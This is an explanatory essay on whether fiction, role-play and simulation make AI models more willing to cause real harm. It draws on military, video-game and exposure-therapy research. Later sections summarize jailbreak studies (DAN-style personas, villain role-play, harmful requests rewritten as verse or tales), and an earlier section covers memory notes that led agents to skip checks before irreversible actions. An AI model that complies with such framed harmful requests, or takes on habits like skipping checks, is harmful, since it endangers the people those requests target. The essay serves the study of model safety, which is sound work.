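# Whether simulation and fictional framing desensitize AI models to harmful actions

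## What desensitization would mean for an AI model

In psychology, desensitization is a weakening of a person's emotional response to something unpleasant after repeated exposure to it. Therapists use it to treat phobias, and armies have used realistic simulation to overcome soldiers' reluctance to kill. Language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and behind "agents", which carry out tasks on a computer by running commands and editing files. Developers train these models to decline some requests, such as those for help with fraud or breaking into a network. But models also encounter a lot of harm that isn't real, because users ask them to play villains and developers train and test them on staged tasks. This has raised the question of whether practice with unreal harm has a similar effect on models, making them more willing to cause real harm.

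The question of desensitization concerns a model's behaviour, so it makes sense whether or not the model has emotions. A model refuses when it declines to produce harmful content or take a harmful action. A frame is what a situation is presented as, or what the model takes it to be: real, fiction, a game, role-play, a test or a simulation. Desensitization would mean that earlier exposure to framed requests makes a model refuse real, unframed ones less often, and that this change lasts. Whether it lasts matters more for a model than for a soldier because of how models work.

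### How a model comes to refuse

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, used to predict what comes next in a text. Developers set the weights by training the model on an enormous body of writing, after which it can continue almost any text, harmful or harmless. The model's tendency to refuse harmful requests comes mostly from later training.

One method is fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a chosen set of examples. Developers write or collect pairs of requests and good answers, then adjust the model's weights to make the good answers more probable. In some pairs, the request is harmful and the good answer is a refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which a mix with about 5% refusal pairs was often enough to produce safe answers to about 95% of toxic prompts. If so little data can teach a model to refuse, a small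 amount might also change that habit.

The other main method is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training adjusts it toward behavior that scores well. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the version OpenAI used for GPT-5. Automated graders give each answer a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is *h* × *s*. A clearly dangerous answer therefore gets zero reward however helpful it is, while a refusal that points to a safe alternative can still score well.

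OpenAI's earlier method trained models to comply or refuse based on the user's apparent intent, which made refusals sensitive to wording. Yuan and colleagues show the older model o3 answering a technical question in full, then refusing a more suspicious-sounding version that asked for the same information. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* gives a more everyday example, in which the model should refuse to give tips for getting away with shoplifting, but its advice on deterring shoplifters could help a thief. A fictional frame also changes a request's apparent intent, so it is not surprising that framing can affect whether a model refuses.

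Agents get much of their practice in artificial environments. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues), which describes the company Cursor's coding model, says that developers train such models mainly in simulated coding environments built to resemble real use as closely as possible. Developers usually run such tasks in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be cut off from real systems.

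Developers do not want the difference in setting to affect safety. In *Claude's Constitution*, the document Anthropic uses to shape its Claude models, Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to behave the same way whether or not it suspects a test, and call it prudent to act as if the consequences may be real. They want its values to stay stable through role-play, and they warn that people can use fiction as cover for harmful requests. They also concede that training environments can be hard to tell from real use. These are aims, and whether training achieves them is an empirical question.

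### Why talking to a model does not usually change it

A chat model reads the conversation so far and writes the next reply. The text it can take in at once is its context window, which is measured in tokens (words or fragments of words). *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested four models with windows of 128,000 to 2 million tokens. Everything in the window can influence the next answer, including a hundred pages of role-play. A new conversation starts with a new window.

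The model's weights, meanwhile, stay the same. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual life of a model as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. A deployed chatbot that is told a thousand violent stories therefore has the same weights for the next user, whereas soldiers still carry the effects of their training when they go home.

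There are marginal exceptions. Cursor feeds its users' reactions back into training and can ship a new version of its model as often as every five hours, according to Jackson and colleagues. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Downes, 2026) discusses an experiment by Jiajun Fan and colleagues in which a model with 27 billion weights repaired a deliberately broken version of itself. If learning during use became common, models could become less likely to refuse even if nobody attacked them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative imagines a coding assistant whose users object to its refusals, mostly for legitimate reasons. The assistant learns that objections usually come from honest people, and it gradually refuses less. The scenario is hypothetical, but the mechanism is plausible.

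Stored memory is a more immediate route to desensitization. Many products save notes between sessions and load them into the next context window. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) had agents do trivial coding chores, such as deleting an out-of-date file, for users who told them to stop asking for confirmation. The agents wrote notes about this. When those notes were loaded in later sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 skipped a needed check before an irreversible action in 66 to 81% of simulated high-stakes episodes, compared with under 1% without memory.

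Those chores involved no fiction, so the experiment doesn't demonstrate desensitization as defined here. It does show that a lasting change can happen without changing the model's weights. Such a change is easier to undo because someone can delete a note, whereas nobody knows how to reliably remove a bad habit from the weights.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

People who say that fiction "desensitizes" a model may mean any of four things, and evidence for one can be irrelevant to another.

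The **frame effect** is the change in harmful compliance while a fictional or test frame is present. To measure it, an experimenter gives the model the same harmful request plainly and inside the frame. If compliance is equal, there is no frame effect for that model and frame. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) uses a stricter design, with a harmless twin for every harmful request and a role-play version of both, to separate a general change in the model's readiness to answer from a change specific to harmful requests. The study also identifies two measurement problems. Requests that the model already grants are uninformative, because role-play can only reverse a refusal that exists. A model that stops refusing may also produce something useless instead of something harmful, so refusals and harmful outputs need separate counts.

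**In-conversation erosion** is a fall in refusals caused by earlier exchanges in the same conversation or agent run. A test for it keeps the final request fixed and varies what comes before. If compliance rises with the number of exchanges framed as fiction or simulation, and returns to its original level in a new conversation, that would support the claim. It would count against the claim if compliance stayed flat or rose just as much after harmless conversation of the same length.

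**Training carry-over** occurs when training in fictional or simulated settings changes a model's weights in ways that alter its behaviour in real settings. A direct test is to train one copy of a model on fiction full of harmful acts and another on harmless fiction, then give both the same plain requests. If the two copies respond alike, nothing has carried over. Askell and Carlsmith write that even quite narrow training often has broad effects on a model's understanding of what it is, which is a reason to take carry-over seriously. Carry-over could also make a model more careful, so it counts as desensitization only if the model refuses less often in real settings.

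The remaining claim concerns a factual mistake, the **misread setting**, in which the model treats a real situation as fictional or simulated. This is a practical concern as well as a theoretical one, because in several incidents in 2026 agents undergoing tests reached real systems. A model that makes this mistake may still refuse any harmful action it recognizes as real, just as a soldier who fires a live round believing it is a blank may be as reluctant to kill as ever.

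To support this claim, an investigator needs some sign that the model thought the setting was not real and that this affected what it did. This often comes from the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts, though that text may not reflect everything that influences the model's behavior. A stronger test is to rerun the model from the same point with clearer evidence that the system is real. If the model then stops, its mistake about the setting probably mattered, but if it continues, the behavior needs another explanation.

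### A before-and-after test

Suppose a model complies with 2% of unframed harmful requests and with 30% of the same requests set in a story. The frame effect is 28 percentage points. This difference would not be evidence of desensitization, because the model has not yet had any exposure that could desensitize it.

Suppose a model complies with 2% of unframed harmful requests and 30% of those framed as fiction. It then receives a long series of framed requests, followed by the unframed ones again. If it still complies with 2% of the unframed requests, it is not desensitized, even if its compliance within fiction has risen to 50%. If it now complies with 12% of them, the increase of 10 percentage points needs an explanation.

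If the second measurement is taken in the same conversation, a rise from 2% to 12% would be in-conversation erosion. In a fresh conversation, with the same weights and no stored memory, the true rate has to be 2% again, because nothing carries over from the first conversation. A rate of 12% there could count as desensitization only if training or saved notes came between the two measurements.

Even then, something other than harmful fiction might explain the 10 points. Length alone can change refusal rates, as Hadeliya and colleagues found when they padded harmful agent tasks with up to 200,000 random tokens. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, though the results section describes only a halving. Grok's success rate on harmless tasks had fallen to zero at that length, so refusing less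 did not make it more capable of carrying out harmful ones.

The test therefore needs a control group: an identical copy of the model that gets equally long, equally elaborate role-play with no harm in it. If the control also drifts, say from 2% to 9%, the estimate for harmful fiction becomes

(12 − 2) − (9 − 2) = 3 points.

If the control stays at 2%, the full 10-point difference remains. Showing another group the same harmful material without a story would help to tell whether the fiction or the harmful content caused the difference.

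The probe requests must also stay the same. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email agent through one mailbox from Enron, the American energy company, covering the months before its collapse. The agent's safety violations increased over time, but so did those of an agent with no memory, because the emails themselves were growing more sensitive. To isolate the effect of accumulated memory, the researchers saved the agent's memory at several points and tested each saved copy on the same set of probes, with a memoryless agent for comparison. A study of fictional exposure could use almost the same design.

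### Practice might teach the difference

Exposure to a lot of clearly labelled fiction could instead make a model better at telling fiction from reality, so that it writes a convincing poisoner in a novel and still refuses to advise a real one. In the example, compliance with unframed requests would stay at 2% or fall to 1%, regardless of how compliance changed within fiction.

Liang and colleagues' notation for memory makes the disagreement precise. Let *c*₀ be the context in which some action is appropriate. An agent can store the lesson as (act, *c*₀), which keeps the context, or as (act, ·), which drops it. An agent that exactly follows the lesson with its context takes no harmful actions elsewhere, while one that exactly follows the lesson without it takes them at a rate of P(*x* ≠ *c*₀), the share of situations *x* that fall outside the original one. The same distinction applies to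 what training leaves in a model's weights when *c*₀ is fiction, and desensitization means that the model has kept the action but lost the fictional context.

In the memory experiments, the label was often lost, and 93% of 599 notes were broader than the user's instruction. Raw transcripts, which preserve the whole context, still raised the rate of unsafe actions to between 10% and 60% in the two models most closely studied. This is some evidence against the optimistic hypothesis, but I would not draw broad conclusions from it.

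The users' words were already imprecise ("you don't need to keep asking me"), whereas a story is usually identified as fiction. Whether a model learns to comply only in fiction probably depends largely on the training examples. If they show only compliance in fiction, the model has no reason to learn that limit. It does have a reason if the examples also include refusals of the same requests made in earnest.

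Training that prevents desensitization could leave the frame effect larger than before, meaning that the model's conduct would depend more on whether a setting is labeled as real. A wrong label could then do more harm, whether a user lies about the setting or the model misreads it.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Studies of people can suggest mechanisms and useful controls, but they cannot settle what happens in a system whose weights stay fixed between conversations. Prompt experiments are easy to run and randomize. They can show whether a fictional or simulated frame changes a model's behavior and whether its resistance to harmful requests erodes during a conversation, but they cannot show whether the effects of training on such material carry over to other settings, because they don't train the model. Measurements of a model's internal activity can help explain a result,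 because a model that complies inside a story may or may not still represent the request as harmful, and its answers alone won't always reveal which.

Only training experiments test carry-over directly, and they involve a trade-off between isolating the cause and testing models close to what people use. Yuan and colleagues faced this trade-off in their work on refusals. They compared two variants of one model that differed only in safety training, which isolated its effect. They also compared two released products, o3 and GPT-5, but differences in design, data or general ability could account for any gap between those.

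Incidents from deployed products can prove that a failure happens outside the laboratory, sometimes with real victims, but they have no control group. An agent that damages a real system after months of simulated training may be desensitized, may have mistaken the system for a simulation, or may have been focused on finishing its task. The damage would look the same in each case.

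## What studies of soldiers, games and exposure therapy show

The military version of the desensitization claim begins with S. L. A. Marshall, a newspaperman turned US Army historian in the Second World War, who interviewed infantry units in groups soon after they had fought. In his book *Men Against Fire* (1947), he claimed that on average no more than 15% of the men had fired at the enemy in an entire engagement, and that even in the most aggressive companies the figure was only about one in four. Machine-gun crews were an exception, and riflemen fired more when a leader nearby demanded it. American Heritage's *The Secret of the Soldiers Who Didn’t Shoot* quotes his explanation that civilian life instils in the soldier a fear of aggression so deep that it "stays his trigger finger" without him quite noticing.

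The army took this seriously and changed how it taught shooting. Recruits had practised slow fire at bull's-eyes 300 yards away. Now they fired quickly at man-shaped targets that popped up 20 to 300 yards away and fell when hit. Marshall later reported that 55% of American infantrymen fired in Korea and that the figure in Vietnam was often close to 100%.

Dave Grossman, a former army officer and psychologist, built a theory on these numbers in *On Killing*, which many soldiers and police officers have read. *Teaching Kids to Kill* attributes the rise to brutalization and two kinds of conditioning. Classical conditioning pairs two stimuli until the first triggers the response to the second. Operant conditioning works through consequences. In training, a human-shaped target appears, the recruit shoots, the target drops, and a good score earns praise. After enough repetitions, the recruit fires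 without deliberating. *Trained to Kill* (1998) extends the argument to children, claiming that violent entertainment uses the same methods as the army.

The theory requires that people strongly resist killing, that practice on lifelike targets weakens this resistance, and that the weakening carries over to living enemies. The firing rates are the only before-and-after measurement in the argument, so they are supposed to establish all three claims.

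### The trouble with Marshall's numbers

The military historian Roger Spiller published the main case against Marshall's figures in 1988, with help from Harold Leinbaugh, a former rifle-company commander who thought them absurd. American Heritage recounts that Marshall said at different times that he had interviewed about 400 companies, 603, and "something over 500". He said each company took at least two days, so 400 would have taken at least 800 days, but the war in Europe ended less than a year after he arrived there. His assistant, John Westover, did not remember him asking who had fired, and Marshall's surviving notebooks contain no tallies.

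The share of soldiers who fire also depends on who is counted. Leinbaugh worked out that in a textbook attack by a division of 13,000 men, only about 1,500 would be moving forward against the enemy, and the rest would have no occasion to shoot. Marshall was writing about infantry in action, so this doesn't refute him, but it shows that a low ratio could easily arise without any reluctance to fire. The one battle he certainly studied in detail, on Makin Island in the Pacific, is evidence against such reluctance. The official account, which he drafted, describes "a wave of shooting hysteria" among men firing at bushes and trees.

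*S. L. A. Marshall's Men Against Fire* (Chambers, 2003) also draws on the memories of Frank Brennan, a lieutenant who escorted Marshall to several group interviews in Korea in 1953. Brennan recalled sessions of an hour or two with about half a dozen men. Marshall took sparse notes, and the question of who had fired came up only incidentally. Brennan thought the method was good for reconstructing a fight, which is different from measuring a firing rate. Chambers concludes that Marshall's famous wartime figure for that rate was probably a guess.

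Even if Marshall's numbers are right, Engen (2011) points out in *S.L.A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire* that he could at best have recorded one action per man. He could not tell whether the same soldiers held back every time or different ones did, and only the first pattern would suggest a stable inner resistance. Soldiers also had many other reasons not to fire, such as exhaustion, fear, having no visible target or being under orders to wait. Canadian soldiers were trained to hold their fire, partly because shooting early gave away their position. In wartime reports from Canadian infantry officers, Engen found complaints about too much undisciplined shooting and none about too little. British and Canadian weapons researchers, who studied more than 100 rifle companies in north-west Europe, do not appear to have noticed mass non-firing either.

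Grossman replied that other evidence supports Marshall's central conclusion. He cited a nineteenth-century French officer's studies, the low killing rates of American Civil War regiments, Argentine conscripts in the Falklands, and FBI studies of police officers who did not fire. He suggested that the Canadians might have fired readily because their marksmanship training was already realistic. He may be right, but this makes the theory harder to test, because low firing rates then count as evidence of a resistance to killing and high rates as evidence that training removed it. The low killing rates in the Civil War are also weak evidence about motives, because men who are trying to kill often miss.

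Marshall's assistant defended him too, in a letter that American Heritage printed as *U.S. Infantrymen Under Fire*. He wrote that he and Marshall had certainly discussed how many men fired, and that many American soldiers were not aggressive. But he put the number of interviews at perhaps a hundred and conceded that Marshall had put a number on something he couldn't measure.

The evidence from Vietnam is stronger because it comes from a survey, though the veterans were recalling events from well over a decade earlier. Russell Glenn, whose article appears on HistoryNet, surveyed 258 veterans of the 1st Cavalry Division in 1987. Only nine said they had never fired at the enemy. Because men might be embarrassed to admit this, Glenn also asked about their comrades, and the veterans estimated that about 84% of those with individual weapons fired in any given engagement. Among respondents who explained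 why a comrade hadn't fired, 80% mentioned fear, which was usually temporary. Moral conviction played a smaller part.

The later figure is therefore plausible, but there is no trustworthy earlier figure to compare it with. Some soldiers in every war have not fired, and Engen allows that Marshall may have noticed a real shortage of fire in some American companies. Practice on realistic targets very likely made men quicker and more accurate, but whether it removed a reluctance to kill is unknown. Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments are another reason not to assume it did. Without any practice, 65% of his subjects gave what they believed was a lethal electric shock because an experimenter told them to. In the terms used for models, that is closer to a frame effect than to desensitization.

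### Violent games

Unlike war, video games can be studied in randomized experiments. In *The Effect of Video Game Violence on Physiological Desensitization to Real-Life Violence*, Carnagey, Anderson and Bushman (2007) had 257 students play a violent or non-violent game for 20 minutes, then watch ten minutes of real violence on video. While watching, those who had played a violent game had lower heart rates and lower skin conductance, a measure of sweating, than those who had played a non-violent one.

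In *Comfortably Numb*, Bushman and Anderson (2009) measured behaviour. After playing a video game for 20 minutes, 320 students overheard a staged fight in which someone got hurt. Those who had played a violent game took 73 seconds on average to help, compared with 16 for the others. Both experiments measured people within minutes of playing, so they are closer to a test for erosion within one conversation than to one for lasting change.

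Meta-analyses, which pool many studies, have mostly measured aggression. They usually report a correlation, *r*, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. *Violent Video Game Effects on Aggression, Empathy, and Prosocial Behavior in Eastern and Western Countries* (Anderson, Shibuya and colleagues, 2010) pooled results from about 130,000 participants and found a correlation of about 0.19 between playing violent video games and aggressive behaviour. Squaring that figure gives the share of variation the two have in common, a little under 4%.

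The dispute is about which studies get published, because if journals prefer positive results, the average effect in published experiments will be too high. *Overstated Evidence for Short-Term Effects of Violent Games on Affect and Behavior* (Hilgard, Engelhardt and Rouder, 2017) reanalysed the same collection and found substantial publication bias among the experiments. After correction, the effect on aggressive behaviour was very small. Kepes, Bushman and Anderson replied that year that other corrections reduce the effect but do not eliminate it. Correction methods give different results when studies vary a lot, so reanalysis alone could not settle the dispute. Surveys that measure gaming and aggression at the same time appeared less affected by publication bias, but they cannot show which causes the other.

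Studies that follow young people over time are better suited to detecting lasting change. In *Metaanalysis of the Relationship Between Violent Video Game Play and Physical Aggression Over Time*, Prescott, Sargent and Hull (2018) combined 24 of them, with more than 17,000 participants. Violent play predicted later physical aggression with a standardized coefficient of about 0.11, which fell to about 0.08 when the researchers adjusted for other characteristics. In *Do Longitudinal Studies Support Long-Term Relationships Between Aggressive Game Play and Youth Aggressive Behaviour?*, Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson (2020) covered 28 studies and about 21,000 young people and got 0.06. The two teams draw opposite conclusions from fairly similar numbers. Prescott's team considers a small, consistent effect meaningful, while Drummond's thinks it is too small to distinguish from flaws in the studies.

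Long-term trials with random assignment are rarer, and they have found no effect. In *Does Playing Violent Video Games Cause Aggression?* (Kühn et al., 2019), adults played either the violent *Grand Theft Auto V* or the peaceful *The Sims 3* daily for two months, or played no game. Of 208 statistical tests on the 77 participants, three showed a harmful change, fewer than the ten or so expected by chance. However, the study was too small to reliably detect a correlation of 0.08, which would take more than a thousand people.

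Lengersdorff, Wagner and colleagues (2023) tested for desensitization in *Neuroimaging and Behavioral Evidence That Violent Video Games Exert No Negative Impact on Human Empathy for Pain and Emotional Reactivity to Violence*. They had 89 men with little experience of violent games play for seven hours over two weeks. Half played a very violent version of a game, and half played the same game with the violence removed, which is much the same control that an experiment on AI models needs. The researchers found no drop in the violent group's responses to another person's pain or to violent images.

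None of this tests Grossman's mechanism very directly, because pressing a button on a controller isn't much like firing a rifle. Whitaker and Bushman's *"Boom, Headshot!"* seemed to test it more directly, but the journal retracted the paper in 2017 because of irregularities in the data. It reported that students who practised on human-shaped targets with a pistol-shaped controller later hit a mannequin's head far more often with a realistic gun. The experiment didn't measure willingness to shoot a person, so even a sound result would have shown only better aim at a mannequin.

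### Therapy and police simulators

Simulated experience appears to have much stronger effects in virtual-reality exposure therapy than in games. A patient who fears heights puts on a headset and stands on a simulated balcony, knowing it isn't real, until the fear subsides. The patient repeats this over several sessions.

*Can Virtual Reality Exposure Therapy Gains Be Generalized to Real-Life?* (Morina, Ijntema and colleagues, 2015) pooled 14 trials for specific phobias that included a behavioural test, such as approaching a live spider. Treated patients did better than people still on a waiting list, with a difference of *g* = 1.41 (*g* is measured in standard deviations, and 0.8 conventionally counts as large). Just after treatment, they did about as well as patients who had faced the real thing (*g* = −0.09). The first figure is probably too high, because waiting lists are an easy comparison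 and many of the trials were small, so the second is better evidence on whether the gains transfer to real life.

The exposure therapy results are good evidence that practice people know is unreal can change how they act in reality. But the therapy reduces fear, which the patients wanted to lose, and a person's unwillingness to hurt someone may not fade in the same way. A fear that has faded in one setting can also return in another, which psychologists call renewal, and some therapists vary the settings of exposure to prevent it.

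Police forces use simulators for a different purpose, to teach officers when not to fire. A suspect appears holding a gun or something harmless, like a phone, and the trainee has to decide quickly. Performance on this task has two parts, which signal detection theory separates. Let *H* be the share of armed suspects the trainee shoots and *F* the share of unarmed ones, and let *z* convert each share into a position on the normal curve. Then

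*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

Here *d′* measures how well the trainee tells the two apart, and *c* how much evidence the trainee needs before shooting.

Suppose an officer shoots 50% of armed suspects and 5% of unarmed ones, so that *d′* is about 1.6. Training that only makes shooting easier might raise the rates to 80% and 20%. *d′* would then barely change, at about 1.7, while *c* would fall from 0.8 to zero. Training that teaches the officer to tell armed from unarmed suspects might give 80% and 5%, raising *d′* to about 2.5. Marshall's ratio of fire measures only something like *H*, so the army could not have determined from a rise in it which of these effects its training had.

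Experience does seem to help people tell armed targets from unarmed ones. In *Across the Thin Blue Line*, Correll, Park and colleagues (2007) gave such a task to 237 police officers and 127 members of the public. The officers were faster and more accurate. Only the civilians needed less evidence to shoot a Black suspect than a white one, although both groups showed racial bias in their reaction times. Officers differ from civilians in more than training, so this comparison is only suggestive.

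Plant and Peruche (2005) tested the effect of practice on about 50 police officers in *The Consequences of Race for Police Officers' Responses to Criminal Suspects*. At first the officers mistakenly shot simulated unarmed Black suspects more often than unarmed white ones. That difference disappeared after many trials in which race did not predict who was armed. Biggs, Cain and Mitroff (2015) found in *Cognitive Training Can Reduce Civilian Casualties in a Simulated Shooting Environment* that practice at stopping a response already under way led people to shoot fewer simulated civilians.

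All these gains were measured in simulators, and fear can outweigh them. *Persistence of Threat-Induced Errors in Police Officers' Shooting Decisions* (Nieuwenhuys, Savelsbergh and Oudejans, 2015) tested 57 Dutch officers on the task with and without a device that fired plastic pellets at them. The officers shot more unarmed suspects under threat. Three weeks of practice did not reduce that effect, even for those who practised under threat.

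### What would have to be true of a model

The analogy holds only if a model has something that practice can weaken. Its refusals qualify, and in one respect they fit better than the resistance to killing that Marshall described, because an experimenter can measure them before and after training. But the therapy results depend on a bodily fear response that fades with exposure, and there is no particular reason to expect a model's refusals to fade after it sees a lot of violence unless something else reduces them.

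Role-play does not change a deployed chatbot's weights, so two months of *Grand Theft Auto* should be compared with further training instead. The null results for games offer little reassurance about such training. The men in the two-week trial added seven hours of play to decades of ordinary life, while fine-tuning can adjust a model directly on whatever examples a developer picks, with no ordinary life in between to counteract them.

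Grossman's account fits AI training best on the subject of reward, because a pop-up target that falls when hit works much like a score in reinforcement learning. The effect depends on which behavior is rewarded. Training that rewards a model for completing every task, including those it should decline, resembles the rifle range. If the model instead loses points for acting when it should have held back, its training is more like a police simulator and could improve its judgment.

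The simulation also has to resemble the real setting, which may make models more susceptible than people. A game controller has no recoil, and no one actually bleeds when a player shoots. But a text-based agent can receive exactly the same characters from a practice server as from a hospital's. When that happens, it has no sensory cue to act differently on the hospital's server than it learned to act in practice.

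People also remember where they learned something. A recruit knows that he was training on a firing range, and a therapy patient knows that the balcony was virtual, even if their reactions have changed. A model generally can't recall its training episodes, so it can't use such memories to counter a habit it learned in them.

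## Experiments that wrap a harmful request in fiction

The simplest experiments on fiction and AI models involve no training. They measure how putting a request inside a story, persona or hypothetical changes a model's response. Many of these framed requests are jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model to answer a request it would normally refuse.

Personas were among the first jailbreaks to become well known. The most famous, "Do Anything Now" or DAN, told ChatGPT to play a chatbot without rules. In *Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde*, Collu, Janssen-Groesbeek and colleagues (2023) had models play more detailed villains and then asked them 40 illicit questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave dangerous information in reply to 38 of them. After the researchers automated the method, GPT-4.1 mini did so for all 40, as scored by GPT-4o mini. Persona attacks therefore still worked on some models released in 2025,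 though these conversations had several steps, so the results don't isolate the effect of a single frame.

Ready-made persona prompts had largely stopped working on Anthropic's models by 2026. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with 7,826 harmful requests, each placed in six fixed templates, one of them in DAN's style. Five AI judges from different companies reviewed the apparent successes, and an answer counted as harmful only if at least four judged it so. Out of 46,956 attempts on each model, Opus 4.8 gave 80 answers that met this standard and Fable 5 gave 17. Even if all 80 came from the DAN-style template, its success rate on Opus 4.8 would be about 1%.

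Frames written for a particular request work more often. Franco also had an attacker model rewrite each request once, using persuasive devices such as authority, role-play and hypotheticals. The rewritten requests succeeded 3.00% of the time against Opus 4.8, 0.42% against Fable 5 and 7.63% against Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, was the easiest to persuade, but Franco used a newer attacker model against it, which may account for part of the difference. These rates can't show how much fictional framing contributes, because they combine fiction with other kinds of persuasion and there is no rate for the plain requests to compare them with.

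### Comparing plain and framed requests

*Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the largest paired comparison, which uses poetry. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues had an AI model rewrite 1,200 harmful requests from the benchmarking consortium MLCommons as verse, keeping the task the same, and sent both versions to 25 models. Three AI judges decided by majority vote whether each answer was unsafe, and human annotators checked 600 of the answers.

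Harmful compliance rose from 8.08% in prose to 43.07% in verse, a frame effect of 35 percentage points. It rose in all twelve categories of harm. Large frame effects are common but avoidable, since their size depended heavily on the developer. Compliance rose from 9.9% to 72.0% for DeepSeek's models and from 8.9% to 65.8% for Google's, but only from 1.8% to 8.7% for OpenAI's and from 2.1% to 5.2% for Anthropic's. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied slightly less often with verse than with prose.

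Poetry is a borderline case of fiction, because a request can be written in verse without being presented as fiction. The poems also combined metre, metaphor and bits of narrative, and the researchers did not test which of these mattered.

*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* tests role-play more directly, using 920 harmful requests and four small open-weight models. The models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the plain requests, depending on the model and the set of requests. Averaged over four role-play set-ups, refusals fell to between 0% and 10.4%. The set-ups were professional scenarios, such as military intelligence work, rather than adventure stories. For three of the four models, only the plain requests came with a standard instruction to be a helpful assistant, so role-play may not explain the whole drop.

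A second experiment in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* removed that problem and measured the effect of each part of the role-play. Adding a scenario to prompts that already had instructions about the form of the answer raised harmful compliance by 38.4 points on average. Adding those instructions to prompts that already had a scenario raised it by 53.7 points, and adding a persona to prompts that had both raised it by 12.4. In these prompts, the persona mattered less than the scenario or the instructions.

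*From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2026), the same team's follow-up to the poetry study, embedded harmful material in 40 short cyberpunk tales and asked 26 models to interpret them. Using the same three judges and human checks, it reported an average attack success rate of 71.3%, ranging from 33% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen3 Max and Llama 4 Scout. Claude Haiku 4.5 had resisted almost all of the poems, so resistance to one literary form doesn't guarantee resistance to another.

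The researchers predicted that their tales would work better than direct requests or ordinary fictional ones, but they report no rates for either kind of request. The models often gave unsafe answers to the tales, but without those rates the study doesn't show how much the storytelling contributed. The tales also supplied some of the harmful material, so it is unclear how much the answers added.

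### Why a story might change the answer

One explanation is that models treat fiction as a legitimate use, which it usually is. Novelists write about murderers and fraudsters, and developers train some models specifically to play characters. If so, a model that complies errs by giving more detail than the story needs, since a poisoning scene can be frightening without the dose. Franco's results give this explanation some support. Fable 5.1 was weakest on requests that could have a plausible professional purpose, such as a novelist's violent scene, whereas Opus 4.8 was weakest on technical ones.

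Another explanation is that stories fall outside what safety training covered, since most of its examples are presumably in ordinary prose. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt named this problem "mismatched generalization" in 2023. It fits the poetry results well, since verse gives the model no new reason to help. Within the GPT-5 family, the frame effect was smallest in the smallest model, at 0.65 points for GPT-5 nano compared with 5.05 for GPT-5. The poetry team suggests that small models may fail to understand metaphorical requests, or may refuse anything unusual.

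Wei and colleagues also described "competing objectives", in which training to be helpful and follow instructions conflicts with training to refuse. A story can strengthen the model's tendency to help without weakening its tendency to refuse, by giving it a well-defined and apparently harmless task. The large effect of the answer instructions in the role-play experiment fits this explanation. Bisconti and colleagues originally attributed their poetry results mainly to mismatched generalization and their story results to competing objectives, but they concede that both mechanisms probably contribute to each set of results.

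These explanations imply different remedies. If stories merely fall outside the training examples, developers can add more stories with little downside. If models comply because fiction is usually legitimate, training them to refuse harmful stories will probably make them refuse some harmless ones too, unless they also learn which details a scene doesn't need. If models comply because their objectives conflict, developers have to change which objective takes priority, and more varied examples may not be enough.

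### What counts as a harmful answer

All of these rates depend on what the judges count as harm. In the poetry study, an answer could count as unsafe for "affirmative or compliant engagement with a harmful request", even if it contained nothing useful. The later story study dropped that criterion. Reading only an answer's opening lines can lead to the opposite mistake, counting a harmful answer as safe. When Franco read a random sample of Fable 5.1's answers that all five judges had rated unsafe, about a fifth began with a refusal or a warning and then supplied the harmful content.

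None of these studies tested whether the answers would help a person do more harm than they could with a search engine. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) is relevant to part of that question, because a model that became much less capable under a jailbreak would be less dangerous. The paper found that frontier models keep their capabilities when jailbroken. However, 19 of its 28 jailbreaks disguise text with ciphers and only nine rely on role-play or other methods, so it is weak evidence about fiction.

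Judges also disagree a great deal. Franco's five judges reviewed the same 6,840 suspect answers, and the share they called harmful ranged from 20.0% to 66.5%, depending on the judge. Requiring a unanimous verdict instead of four votes out of five would cut Fable 5.1's overall rate from 8.19% to 4.11%, and Opus 4.8's from 5.76% to 1.37%.

Such errors do less damage to a comparison than to a single rate, provided they are equally common on both sides. Suppose a share *p* of answers is truly harmful, and a judge catches a share *s* of those but also wrongly flags a share *f* of the harmless ones. The measured rate is then

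*m* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*).

Suppose a judge labels a share *s* of harmful answers and a share *f* of harmless answers as harmful. If *s* and *f* are the same for plain and framed answers, the measured frame effect is (*s* − *f*)(*p*₁ − *p*₀), where *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the true rates of harmful answers without and with the frame. An imperfect judge that flags harmful answers more often than harmless ones will then understate a real effect but can't create one. However, a judge may find a harmless crime story more suspicious than a harmless plain answer. If *f* is 2% for plain answers and 10% for stories, the measured effect will be 8 percentage points even if no answer was harmful.

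The poetry study guarded against this by including both kinds of prompt in its human check, and it reports strong agreement between people and the judges. A 35-point gap is also too large for an error of that size to explain. One weakness is that all three judges were among the 25 models under test, so each graded some of its own responses.

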